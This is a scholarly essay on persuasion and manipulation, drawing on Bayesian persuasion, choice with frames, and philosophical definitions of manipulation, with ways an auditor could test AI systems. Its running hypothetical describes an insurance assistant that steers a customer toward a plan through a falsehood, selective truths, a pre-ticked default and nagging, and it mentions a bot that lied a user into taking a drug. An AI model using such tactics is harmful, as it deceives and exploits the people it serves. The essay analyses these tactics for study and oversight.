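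Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion in words as influence by pressure, and give the example of a robber with a gun, but their formula has no term for a threat or penalty. A friend who openly asks you to close the window, and gets you to do it, could therefore count as having coerced you, which seems wrong. Nozick's conditions for coercion exclude the friend because you would be no worse off if you refused. To distinguish coercion from an open request, the logic would need a similar condition that compares the outcome of refusing with a baseline.

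## Information and framing that leave every option open

The bot got John to take an addictive drug by lying to him. A system can also change what a person chooses while telling only the truth and leaving every option open, either by selecting which facts the person learns or by presenting the same facts and options differently.

### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether one person can steer another who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the first is trying to do. Their example is a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but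 he must report whatever he finds.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get a "guilty" result. Exactly half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

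No investigation could get him more. The judge's belief starts at 0.3. If she updates it by Bayes' rule, her possible later beliefs, weighted by how often she comes to hold them, must average 0.3 as well. Here they do:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

If the judge convicts a share s of defendants, and her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 for each of them, her average belief across all defendants is at least 0.5 × s. That average must equal 0.3, so s can't exceed 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule sets no other limit. For any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3, some investigation would produce it.

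| Investigation | Convicted, per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's work, because it leads her to convict 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones, and she considers the two outcomes equally bad.

Nobody has lied to the judge. She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she draws the right conclusion from every result. Yet he has changed the verdict for 60 of every 100 defendants. Influence that appeals only to a person's reason can therefore still steer them toward a particular outcome, and a definition that contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion should account for this.

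An insurance assistant could do the same with a questionnaire. Suppose plan C suits 30 of every 100 customers, and customers buy it if the chance that it suits them is at least one half. If the questionnaire recommended C to those 30 and to 30 of the others, all 60 would buy it, even if the operator printed the questionnaire's error rate at the top.

### What the result assumes

The prosecutor has to commit to an investigation and report the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American law requires something close to this, since a prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Similarly, medical researchers have to register a trial before they enrol patients if they want a major journal to consider it. Few salespeople face such rules, but the result still puts an upper limit on what they can gain, because a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can.

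*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when commitment sometimes fails. In its example, a central bank usually issues an honest report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader wants, and a firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which it has received. In the trial example, suppose the judge knows that in one case in ten the prosecutor can replace the result with "guilty". Four of the 40 innocent people the test would have cleared now get "guilty" results, so only 30 of the 64 "guilty" results are correct, or 47 percent, and the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor can get back to 60 convictions by running a more accurate test to offset the forgeries. If he can forge more than three results in seven, even a perfect test won't persuade her to convict.

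Both sides also have to know how common guilt is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all maximised convictions, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so the rate of guilt is 20 percent. But it could also be almost 70 percent, if all of the convicted and nearly half of the acquitted were guilty. In insurance, the customer is more likely to be the one who lacks this knowledge, because the insurer has years of claims data. The customer's ignorance needn't protect her. According to *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of the field, the sender can almost always gain by providing some information when the two sides start with different beliefs and the receiver's action depends only on the average of what she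 expects. This is true even if the receiver's mistake already favours the sender.

The prosecutor's conviction rate also depends on the judge's standard of proof. He can get convictions in a share of cases equal to the rate of guilt divided by the probability of guilt she requires. If she requires 90 percent, he can get 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 33 percent, which is still more than he would get by revealing the whole truth. Robertson finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, as long as he doesn't underestimate this aversion. If he designs his investigation for a judge who requires 50 percent but she requires 90 percent, he gets no convictions.

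Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, senders used a noisy test and receivers acted as its results suggested. But such experiments have a short list of possible facts, which a conversation with an assistant may lack. Tadepalli, in a post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, applies the model to persuasive AI and expects that defining every possible state of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. For AI assistants, the model is therefore better for showing what honest influence can do than for predicting how much of it there will be.

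### Adding a defence attorney

The prosecutor's advantage also depends on having no opponent. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) add a defence attorney who always wants an acquittal and can commission her own tests. In the only equilibrium, the judge learns the whole truth and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

To see why, take the 60 defendants with "guilty" results. The defence could run a further test that proves two of them guilty. Of the remaining 58, 28 are guilty, or 48 percent, so the judge acquits all 58. The prosecutor can't remove that result, but he could add a test that clears two innocent people. That would leave 28 guilty among 56, or 50 percent, and the judge would convict them all. In the model both sides choose their tests at the same time rather than taking turns, but the example shows why one of them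 would always want to add something to an incomplete investigation when neither can remove what the other has revealed.

This works because the two lawyers want opposite things. Gentzkow and Kamenica also imagine the trial of a confessed terrorist, where the open question is whether the CIA got the confession by torture. Both lawyers worry that revealing the answer would help terrorist groups train their members. If they worry enough, neither reveals anything. Rival insurers could similarly all want to keep quiet about how often the industry refuses claims, in which case a second assistant paid by a second insurer wouldn't help. Competition can even leave the receiver worse off, if the senders reveal something unimportant when they would all have preferred to reveal something she needs.

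The effect of competition also depends on its details. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals information only about its own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but full disclosure comes only in the limit of infinitely many. But *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) shows that a receiver who picks one sender to deal with gets the full benefit of the information if the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. In the laboratory, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders revealed more in total than one did.

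### Acts 3 and 5

In act 5 of the insurance case, the assistant tells the woman only the truths that favour C. She doesn't know that it leaves out whatever counts against C, so she may assume that C's hospital bill is like B's. If she knew how the assistant picks its facts, she could take its silence about the bill as a bad sign, and she would buy A if she guessed that the bill was more than 4,000 dollars. The assistant's method therefore relies on her ignorance. The prosecutor's method, though it looks similar, doesn't need the judge to be ignorant, since the judge knows how the investigation produces its results.

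An auditor could therefore explain the selection to a random group of customers. If they buy C as often as before, the assistant is steering them as the prosecutor steers the judge. If sales of C fall, the assistant had been relying on customers not knowing what it left out. Either way, act 5 influences customers through information, and it can do harm even if every sentence is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about nudges that only inform people, since someone has to select the information. Even accurate nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste.

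Act 3, the true fact about the clinic, is also influence through information. It seems much better because C really is the best plan for a woman who values the clinic enough, but whether it is better depends on what the assistant tells customers whose clinic C doesn't cover. If it tells them that C doesn't cover their clinic, it is giving everyone the whole truth on this point. If it keeps quiet, act 3 is the same as act 5, with a customer for whom the fact happened to be favourable. An auditor has to read other customers' conversations as well as hers to tell which it is.

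### Choice with frames

A system can also influence a person's choice without changing their information. Economists usually describe a choice by the set of available options, A. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) adds a frame, f, which is anything the chooser can observe that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. We can write c(A, f) for what a person chooses from A under frame f.

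This gives a clear definition of influence by framing. If f₀ is the baseline frame, a system that shows f instead influences the choice by framing when

c(A, f) ≠ c(A, f₀)

with the options and the chooser's information about them the same on both sides. For a group of people, we can compare the two splits, as we did when the ticked box moved customers from 50/30/20 to 20/20/60.

Salant and Rubinstein model a default as a bonus added to the utility of the default option. The chooser keeps the default if this total is at least as high as the utility of every other option, and otherwise takes the best option. For the woman in the insurance case, the expected cost is 2,000 dollars for A, 2,100 for B and 2,200 for C. The table shows what she buys from the full list when the bonus is worth 150 dollars to her and when it is worth 250.

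| Plan ticked in advance | She buys, with a bonus of 150 | She buys, with a bonus of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| C | A | C |

Other frames work through the order of the options. Someone who takes the first acceptable plan on a list will buy whichever acceptable plan the assistant puts first. Someone with patience for only two plans will buy the better of the first two.

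Not everything that accompanies a set of options is a frame. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. Which man is suitable depends on who the woman is, so her identity is not a frame. Similarly, if the woman using the assistant thinks it ticked the box for C because C suits people like her, the tick gives her information, or misinformation, and she may be reasonable to follow it.

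### Welfare when choices conflict

If the woman buys A from one version of the form and C from another, we can't tell from her choices which plan is better for her. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Where her choices conflict, this rule leaves the options unranked. They show that no rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a person's choice. They also show that the rankings never form a cycle, with x better than y, y better than z and z better than x.

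With a bonus of 150 dollars, the woman never buys C when she could have A, so A is better for her than C. But she buys B over A when B is ticked, and C over B when C is ticked and A is unavailable, so the rule can't rank B against either of the others. With a bonus of 250 dollars, it can't rank any of the plans.

If ticking C moves the woman from A to C, she has chosen each plan when the other was available, so the rule can't determine whether the tick harmed her. The same is true of any frame that changes a person's choice, and these are the cases where an auditor would most want the rule's help.

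Bernheim and Rangel allow us to discard some choices before applying the rule, such as those made when something confused or manipulated the chooser. If we discard the choice with the ticked box, A wins again. But then we need to know what counts as manipulation before we apply the rule, so we can't use the rule to define it. To show how hard this can be, they describe a person who picks x in the moment but y a day ahead. Some people would trust the cooler judgement made a day ahead, while others would say that only someone in the moment can properly appreciate the reward, and the choices alone can't settle which view is right.

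What counts as part of the frame is also a matter of judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the car. The tick on the woman's form is part of the frame because it affects only how she chooses, and her insurance would be identical without it. This test is a practical answer to Broome's suggestion that "C, already ticked" might be a different option from "C, not ticked".

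Salant and Rubinstein have a deeper doubt about treating what people choose as what is good for them. Suppose someone always buys the first acceptable plan on a list. Depending on the order, she could buy any of the acceptable plans, so she appears to be indifferent between them. But she may much prefer one of them, and would benefit from a list that put it first.

### Sellers who choose the frame

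Dalton and Ghosal (2010) observe in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* that both of these theories take the frame as given. But an assistant's operator chooses the frame and can choose it for profit. *Contracts with Framing*, by Salant and Siegel, models a seller who does this. The frame makes a product more attractive for a while, and buyers who overpaid return it once the effect wears off. The right to return the product therefore limits what the seller can gain. If the woman can cancel plan C when she notices that A would have been 200 dollars cheaper, ticking the box earns the insurer little, but she has no such protection if the contract binds her for a year.

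Software can also choose a different frame for each person. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, imagines a cafeteria that rearranges its food for each person who walks in, and argues that websites and apps already do something like this, mostly without our noticing. An assistant might tick C only for customers who tend to keep defaults, and put it first for those who read only the top of a list. An auditor who tested one frame on everybody would then underestimate the influence. The auditor should instead compare the assistant's whole method of assigning frames with a simple alternative, such as giving everyone the same list with nothing ticked.

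Changes in framing often come with changes in information. Susser describes how Uber used to show its drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but left the colours. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours then had less information about what doing so would earn them, so we can't attribute the effect of the new map to framing alone.

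### Nudges and the crowded subway

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to get people to make better choices. Many nudges are frames. A cafeteria manager might put healthy food at eye level, or a surgeon might describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate rather than a 10 percent fatality rate. The two rates describe the same risk, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate.

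Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative because framing a decision is often unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, to make the rival late. Some bumping was inevitable, but this doesn't excuse Jones for choosing whom to bump and when. Similarly, the fact that people always face some non-rational influences doesn't by itself justify using one on purpose.

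A defender could reply that Jones harms his rival, while a nudge is supposed to help. That is a fair difference, but this reply relies on the nudge's good aim, and the unavoidability argument was meant to defend nudging without relying on that. The argument is also weaker than it seems when a more neutral method is available. The surgeon could give both rates and toss a coin to decide which comes first. The order would still affect individual patients, but she would no longer be using it to push them towards the operation.

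The frame in Act 6 is even easier to avoid, because the insurance assistant can leave every box on the form unticked. All three plans stay one click away, and the act is influence by framing for every customer who ends up with C because of the tick but didn't take the tick as advice. To find out how many did take it as advice, an auditor could tell a random group of customers that an insurer paid for the tick. Those who then switch to another plan probably trusted the tick as a recommendation. Customers who still keep C, but would have chosen A or B from an unticked form, are responding to the default itself.

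## What makes influence manipulative

Some customers keep plan C only because its box was already ticked. No one lied to them or took away any of their options, but many would still feel manipulated if they learned that an insurer had paid to have the box ticked. Whether they would be right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have defined it in at least seven ways.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the problem with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has given her his reasons, but they haven't changed her mind. He could now exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. People would ordinarily call all of these manipulation. A good definition should capture what they have in common without also covering honest arguments or wearing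 a smart suit to a job interview. To apply the definition to AI, we also need to know whether it requires a manipulator with a mind, and whether an outsider could check that a case meets it.

### Hidden influence

In *The Concept of Manipulation*, the political theorist Alan Ware (1981) held that a manipulated person either doesn't know or doesn't understand how someone else is affecting their choices. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known version of this view, in which manipulating people means influencing their decisions in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Online manipulation does this with information technology by targeting weaknesses in how people decide.

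In one example, you love martinis, worry about your weight, and plan to spend the evening drinking. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you stay sober. The articles are accurate, and you already agreed that you shouldn't drink. But you would probably feel manipulated if you later found out why your friends had posted them.

The view has more trouble with influence that people can see. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know what the teenager is doing. Anne Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though Mike's tactic may be obvious to her. Moti Gorin describes an employee who drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping that she will relapse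 and lose a promotion. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes an expert in targeted advertising who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the ads work, but they still make her doubt her plan not to have children.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that such cases are manipulation. They argue that someone who sees the influence either can't resist it and is coerced, or can resist it but doesn't and is persuaded by bad reasons. They also hesitate to call it manipulation when Uber lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening. However, this reply uses "coercion" too broadly. The employee who offers drinks threatens nobody, so by Nozick's conditions the offer isn't coercion, however strong the craving.

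Another defence is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Whitfield's definition in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020) requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. This fits many politicians, but the teenager's intention isn't hidden either.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether someone is manipulated depends on how alert they are. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues would think. On the hidden-influence view, he manipulates her only if she doesn't notice. Klenk fears that this view would lead governments to educate the public instead of regulating sellers. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum partly answer this objection by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person should expect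 to succeed. The salesman's tactic could be a manipulative practice even if this buyer saw through it.

It can also be unclear what "hidden" means. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as "intentional and covert influence". They think content recommenders can meet this definition, because developers typically train them to influence users by any means, including appeals to biases and emotions. A reader of the post objected that anything can play on the biases of the wrong person, so the line between covert and open influence would be subjective.

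Cass Sunstein similarly asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that people rely on reliable assumptions. A smoker can guess that health officials want to put her off smoking, and roughly how the picture does it. The influence would be covert if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials in the hope that smokers would take up drinking instead. On this view, influence that plays on a bias is covert only if it also makes a reasonable assumption about who is behind it, why, or how it works turn out false. People may still disagree about which assumptions are reasonable, but this reply makes the reader's objection much weaker.

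An auditor can't settle the matter by asking users what influenced them. In 2008, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues hung messages about saving energy on doors in California. The most effective message said that most neighbours already saved energy, yet residents rated their neighbours' habits as the least important reason for saving it. Alan Strudler's version of the view suggests a better test. He calls influence manipulative when it works through a chain of events that succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain". By this test, act 5 is manipulation if telling customers how the assistant picks its facts would reduce sales of C. The prosecutor's steering of the judge is not manipulation.

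Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. The designers' intention is enough, so the system itself doesn't need a mind, but an assistant that learned a covert tactic on its own would be hard to classify.

### Getting in the way of reasons

The common claim that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow if we take it literally. It then covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as films portray them, but none of Irving's tactics. If we instead count every non-rational influence, we include some that aren't manipulative. Graphic pictures of car crashes can discourage texting at the wheel without giving drivers any new information. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects. A candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer little idea of how she looks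 on other days.

Three philosophers therefore ask whether the influence makes a person worse at responding to reasons.

- Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect someone's deliberation for the worse.
- Gorin suggests that it is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.
- Massimo Renzo suggests that it intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

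On Hanna's definition, the crash pictures are harmless if they make drivers take a real danger as seriously as it deserves. The definitions also fit a case from Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025), in which a property company gets tenants to think only about the monthly rent and overlook very high charges for electricity, water and repairs. The tenants are still reasoning, but they leave out some of the largest costs.

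Renzo's clause about the wrong reason covers manipulation that leads to a good choice. Suppose the clinic is worth 300 dollars a year to the woman in the insurance case, but she doesn't know that C covers it. C is then 100 dollars better for her than A. If the assistant sells her C by lying about her risk of a hospital stay, she buys the right plan. On Renzo's view, the assistant still manipulates her, because she buys the plan for the wrong reason.

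The main difficulty is that people have several kinds of reasons. In another of Sunstein's cases, a father asks his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California, and mentions all the years he spent raising the child and how little time he may have left. If the child owes him a visit, the guilt may improve the child's response to moral reasons, even if it also leads the child to overlook good practical reasons to stay at home. The definitions don't specify which of these effects determines whether the father's request is manipulative.

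All three also refer to something intentional or deliberate, so strictly they require a manipulator with intentions. If we dropped that requirement, an auditor could test part of what remains by asking customers to find the plan with the lowest expected cost and comparing how often they succeed with and without the assistant. This would measure their response to only one kind of reason.

### Trickery

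Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief. In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle extended this idea to other states of mind. He defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Claudia Mills similarly wrote that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

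Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by leading him to believe falsehoods, but also by making him suspicious without good grounds and angry beyond reason. In act 5 of the insurance case, the woman thinks about the low price and the clinic when she should also be thinking about the 5,000 dollars.

Philosophers disagree about even some simple cases of temptation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum imagine friends who openly parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. They are sure that the friends aren't manipulating her, although Noggle's definition seems to imply that they are, since they create a desire that she has no good reason to have. Gorin describes an employee who does much the same thing with a worse motive and a more vulnerable target, and he thinks this clearly is manipulation. Intuitions about temptation are therefore weak evidence for or against any of these definitions.

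Open pressure is a more serious problem. If Irving tells Tonya he will sulk and really will, her belief about him is true. On Noggle's "Mistake Account" (2025), pressure is still manipulative when it makes people act against their own better judgement, because acting that way is also a mistake.

On this account, the nagging in act 7 is manipulation if it wears the woman down, but not if it bothers her so much that it makes sense to buy C to stop it. That exception seems doubtful, because the assistant could then avoid manipulating her by bothering her more.

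### Whose standard of fault?

If manipulation makes someone's state of mind faulty, a definition of it needs a standard for what counts as a fault. Noggle's original account and Mills's use the manipulator's own standard, while Hanna argues for an objective one.

Barnhill's story about Mike and Janice counts against using the manipulator's own standard to judge whether an emotion is faulty. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by that standard he isn't giving her a faulty emotion. If he has still manipulated her, manipulation must depend on some other standard.

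But an objective standard can miss failed attempts to deceive. Suppose the assistant's operator believes that a customer has a one-in-five chance of a hospital stay. To sell her plan C, the operator tells her the chance is one in ten, which happens to be correct. The operator was trying to manipulate her but gave her a true belief. The table shows the result under each standard when the operator says "one in ten".

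| What the operator believes | The true chance is one in ten | The true chance is one in five |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | No fault by either standard | Fault by the objective standard only |
| One in five | Fault by the manipulator's standard only | Fault by both standards |

An operator who believes "one in ten" when the truth is one in five has made an honest mistake, which few people would call manipulation. An objective standard therefore works better with a requirement of intent. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this question. In her own definition, the manipulated person falls short of the ideals in ways that are typically, or in this case probably, against their self-interest.

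An objective standard is easier to apply to an AI system because we don't need to know what the system believes. An auditor can check a stated risk against hospital records, but has no similar way to check how guilty a daughter should feel. An auditor can also mistake a difference in values for a fault. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described some sales practices as manipulative, Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. A customer who is short of cash may have good reasons to buy C.

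In *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), Dowding and Oprea try to do without such ideals. Dowding had earlier proposed that honest persuaders offer only reasons they accept themselves. An atheist who openly argues from the Bible to change a Christian's mind would break this rule. The newer account relaxes it and separates manipulative from non-manipulative influence by two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty. It also measures the degree of manipulation with a "hypothetical disclosure test", which depends on what would happen if the influencer revealed what they were doing. An auditor can run an actual disclosure trial on an AI, but whether the AI's testimony is honest may depend on what, if anything, it believes.

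### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor hasn't rationally persuaded the patient, and he hasn't used coercion either, because refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. On this view, manipulation is pressure that makes refusing unpleasant but not unreasonable. Joel Feinberg likewise put manipulation on a spectrum of force, below coercion and above simple requests.

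The account of manipulation as pressure fits peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail well, but it doesn't cover Iago, who deceives Othello without pressing him to do anything. Most of its defenders can easily answer this objection, because they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

The account of manipulation as pressure may also be too broad. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after you have asked them to stop is putting pressure on you, but this seems rude rather than manipulative. Joel Rudinow suggested that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that the manipulator believes will make the person unable to resist.

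The basic account doesn't require the source of influence to have a mind, because reminders can be unpleasant whether or not anyone meant them to be. An auditor could count the reminders and ask customers how much they would pay to switch them off. The line between pressure and coercion is as unclear here as it was for Zimmerman's threats.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own proposal looks at how the manipulator chooses a method. In the 2021 version, M's action is manipulative if and only if

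1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Mike's guilt trip fits this account if he would have used it whether or not it showed Janice a good reason to stay home. The account also covers Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win the election, and who would use slogans if those worked better.

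*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) calls this indifference, replacing Klenk's earlier term "careless" influence, because many manipulators plan carefully. It also replaces the manipulator's aim with a function. An influence is manipulative if it has the function of affecting people and the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no one intended this. YouTube's "watch next" system selects videos to keep people watching, whether or not the videos give them any reason to watch.

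*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) holds that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has agency. This view fits AI systems better than accounts that require intentions. Carroll and colleagues, by contrast, treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate axes of manipulation.

The main objection is that the account covers too much. Few sellers choose their methods to reveal a buyer's reasons. Even act 3, the true fact about the clinic, would be manipulative if the assistant mentioned it only because doing so helps sell C. Klenk accepts that many ordinary sales are manipulative, and replies that calling them so needn't imply blame. This is consistent, but it makes the label much less useful to a regulator who has to decide what to forbid. In the 2024 post, Klenk says a key challenge is to avoid defining manipulative generative AI too broadly.

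The verdict on act 3 is more plausible if the assistant says nothing to customers whose clinic isn't covered by C. An auditor with access to the company could check how it selected the assistant's messages. Klenk suggests a counterfactual question for such cases. For a meditation app, the question is whether its designers would have sent the same notifications even if they hadn't shown users any reason to meditate. If so, the notifications are manipulative.

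In 2021, Klenk also suggested that most AI systems might be unable to aim at revealing reasons because they couldn't understand causality. This is out of date, since current language models can explain the reasons for and against a health plan. The question now is whether their developers trained them to explain those reasons or simply to sell the plan.

### Two kinds of manipulation, or no definition

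Some cases of manipulation involve trickery and others involve pressure, so a definition could join the two with "or". Rudinow took this approach in 1978, defining manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, where the weakness clause covers pressure.

However, his own best-known example does not fit this account easily. A man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him because the officer requested it. The man seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist as well as the officer, though he neither deceived her nor exploited a weakness in her. Mills would reply that he changed her situation, not her mind, and that "manipulation" should cover only certain ways of changing someone's mind. This distinction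 is close to the one Raz drew.

Defining manipulation as either deception or pressure also doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation combines elements of coercion and deception, but peer pressure can work without deception, and misdirection can work without pressure.

Felicia Ackerman concluded that no definition of manipulation will work. Deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and appeals to non-rational impulses all make an act more likely to be manipulative, but none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen (2025) agrees, and argues that we call influence manipulative when it resembles operating a machine. He lists features that strengthen the resemblance, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want. An act can have more or fewer of these features, so manipulation has no sharp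 boundary. Whitfield disagrees, and argues that political manipulation, at least, is a single concept with necessary and sufficient conditions.

Barnhill suggests that, without first settling what makes influence manipulative, we can name the feature that bothers us, such as a hidden payment, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. An auditor could do this without using the word "manipulation". Cohen's features could also serve as a checklist, even for a system without intentions, which might show many of them. But two auditors could weigh the same features differently and reach opposite conclusions.

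### Disrespect for reflective choice

Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) agrees that there is no single definition, but for many important cases it defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The property company that hides its charges behind a low rent is an example.

Sunstein's earlier definition said that manipulative influence doesn't "sufficiently" engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum asked how much would be sufficient. Klenk objected that people often have good reasons to act without reflecting, so an influence that doesn't engage reflection, such as shouting "duck!" at someone, needn't be manipulative. The new wording, based on respect, handles this example better because most people would welcome the shout. But what counts as respect is still a question about values,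 and it is especially hard to answer for defaults. In one of Sunstein's test cases, a city makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out to save money. Some of the people this default influences never think about it, though they are free to do so at any time.

The border between manipulation and deception isn't sharp either. Sunstein's test cases for manipulation include a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 in mandatory fees. A nearly identical case, a $199 air ticket that costs $299 with fees, appears as an example of deception.

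Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law, as long as it identifies the kinds of manipulation governments should regulate. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques without defining manipulation in general. It is unclear whether a system without a mind can disrespect anyone, though its operator can. An auditor could at least test whether customers understood the main costs of a plan before they bought it.

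### Acts 4 to 7

The table applies the accounts to the falsehood, the one-sided truths, the ticked box and the nagging. It assumes that the operator chose all four because they sell plan C.

| Account | 4. Falsehood | 5. One-sided truths | 6. Default | 7. Nagging | Needs a mind? | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | If she can't tell why C is ticked | No | Yes, perhaps the designer's | Whether disclosure removes the effect |
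| Impaired response to reasons | Yes | Yes | If habit overrides her reasons | If it wears her down | Yes, as written | Success at a stated aim |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes | If she takes the tick for advice | Only on the Mistake Account | Only by the manipulator's standard | False claims and omissions |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Yes | No | Number and cost of reminders |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | How the operator selects messages |
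| Rudinow | Yes | Yes | If habit is the targeted weakness | If it targets a weakness | Yes | Deception and targeting |
| No single definition | Clear case | Clear case | Borderline | Borderline | No | Each feature separately |
| Sunstein | Yes, but also a lie | Yes | Unclear | If it wears her down | Unclear | Whether customers understood the costs |

Every account except the pressure account classes acts 4 and 5 as manipulative, and few defenders of the pressure account think that pressure is the only form of manipulation. An auditor can therefore call both acts manipulative without choosing between the other accounts. The default and the nagging are harder to judge, because the verdict can differ between two customers who saw the same screen but bought C for different reasons.

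## Whether the system must aim at the influence

In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Stuart Armstrong imagines several versions of the day in September 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not reporting a missile warning. In one, Petrov had porridge that morning, and we know that he would have decided differently after eggs. In another, someone who knew this served him porridge to get that decision. In a third, a man with a gun forced him to keep quiet.

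Using the gun to influence Petrov's decision is coercion. The two breakfasts are harder to tell apart, because Petrov eats the same porridge and makes the same decision in both cases, so any measure of the porridge's effect gives the same result. Yet Armstrong counts only the breakfast intended to influence the decision as manipulation.

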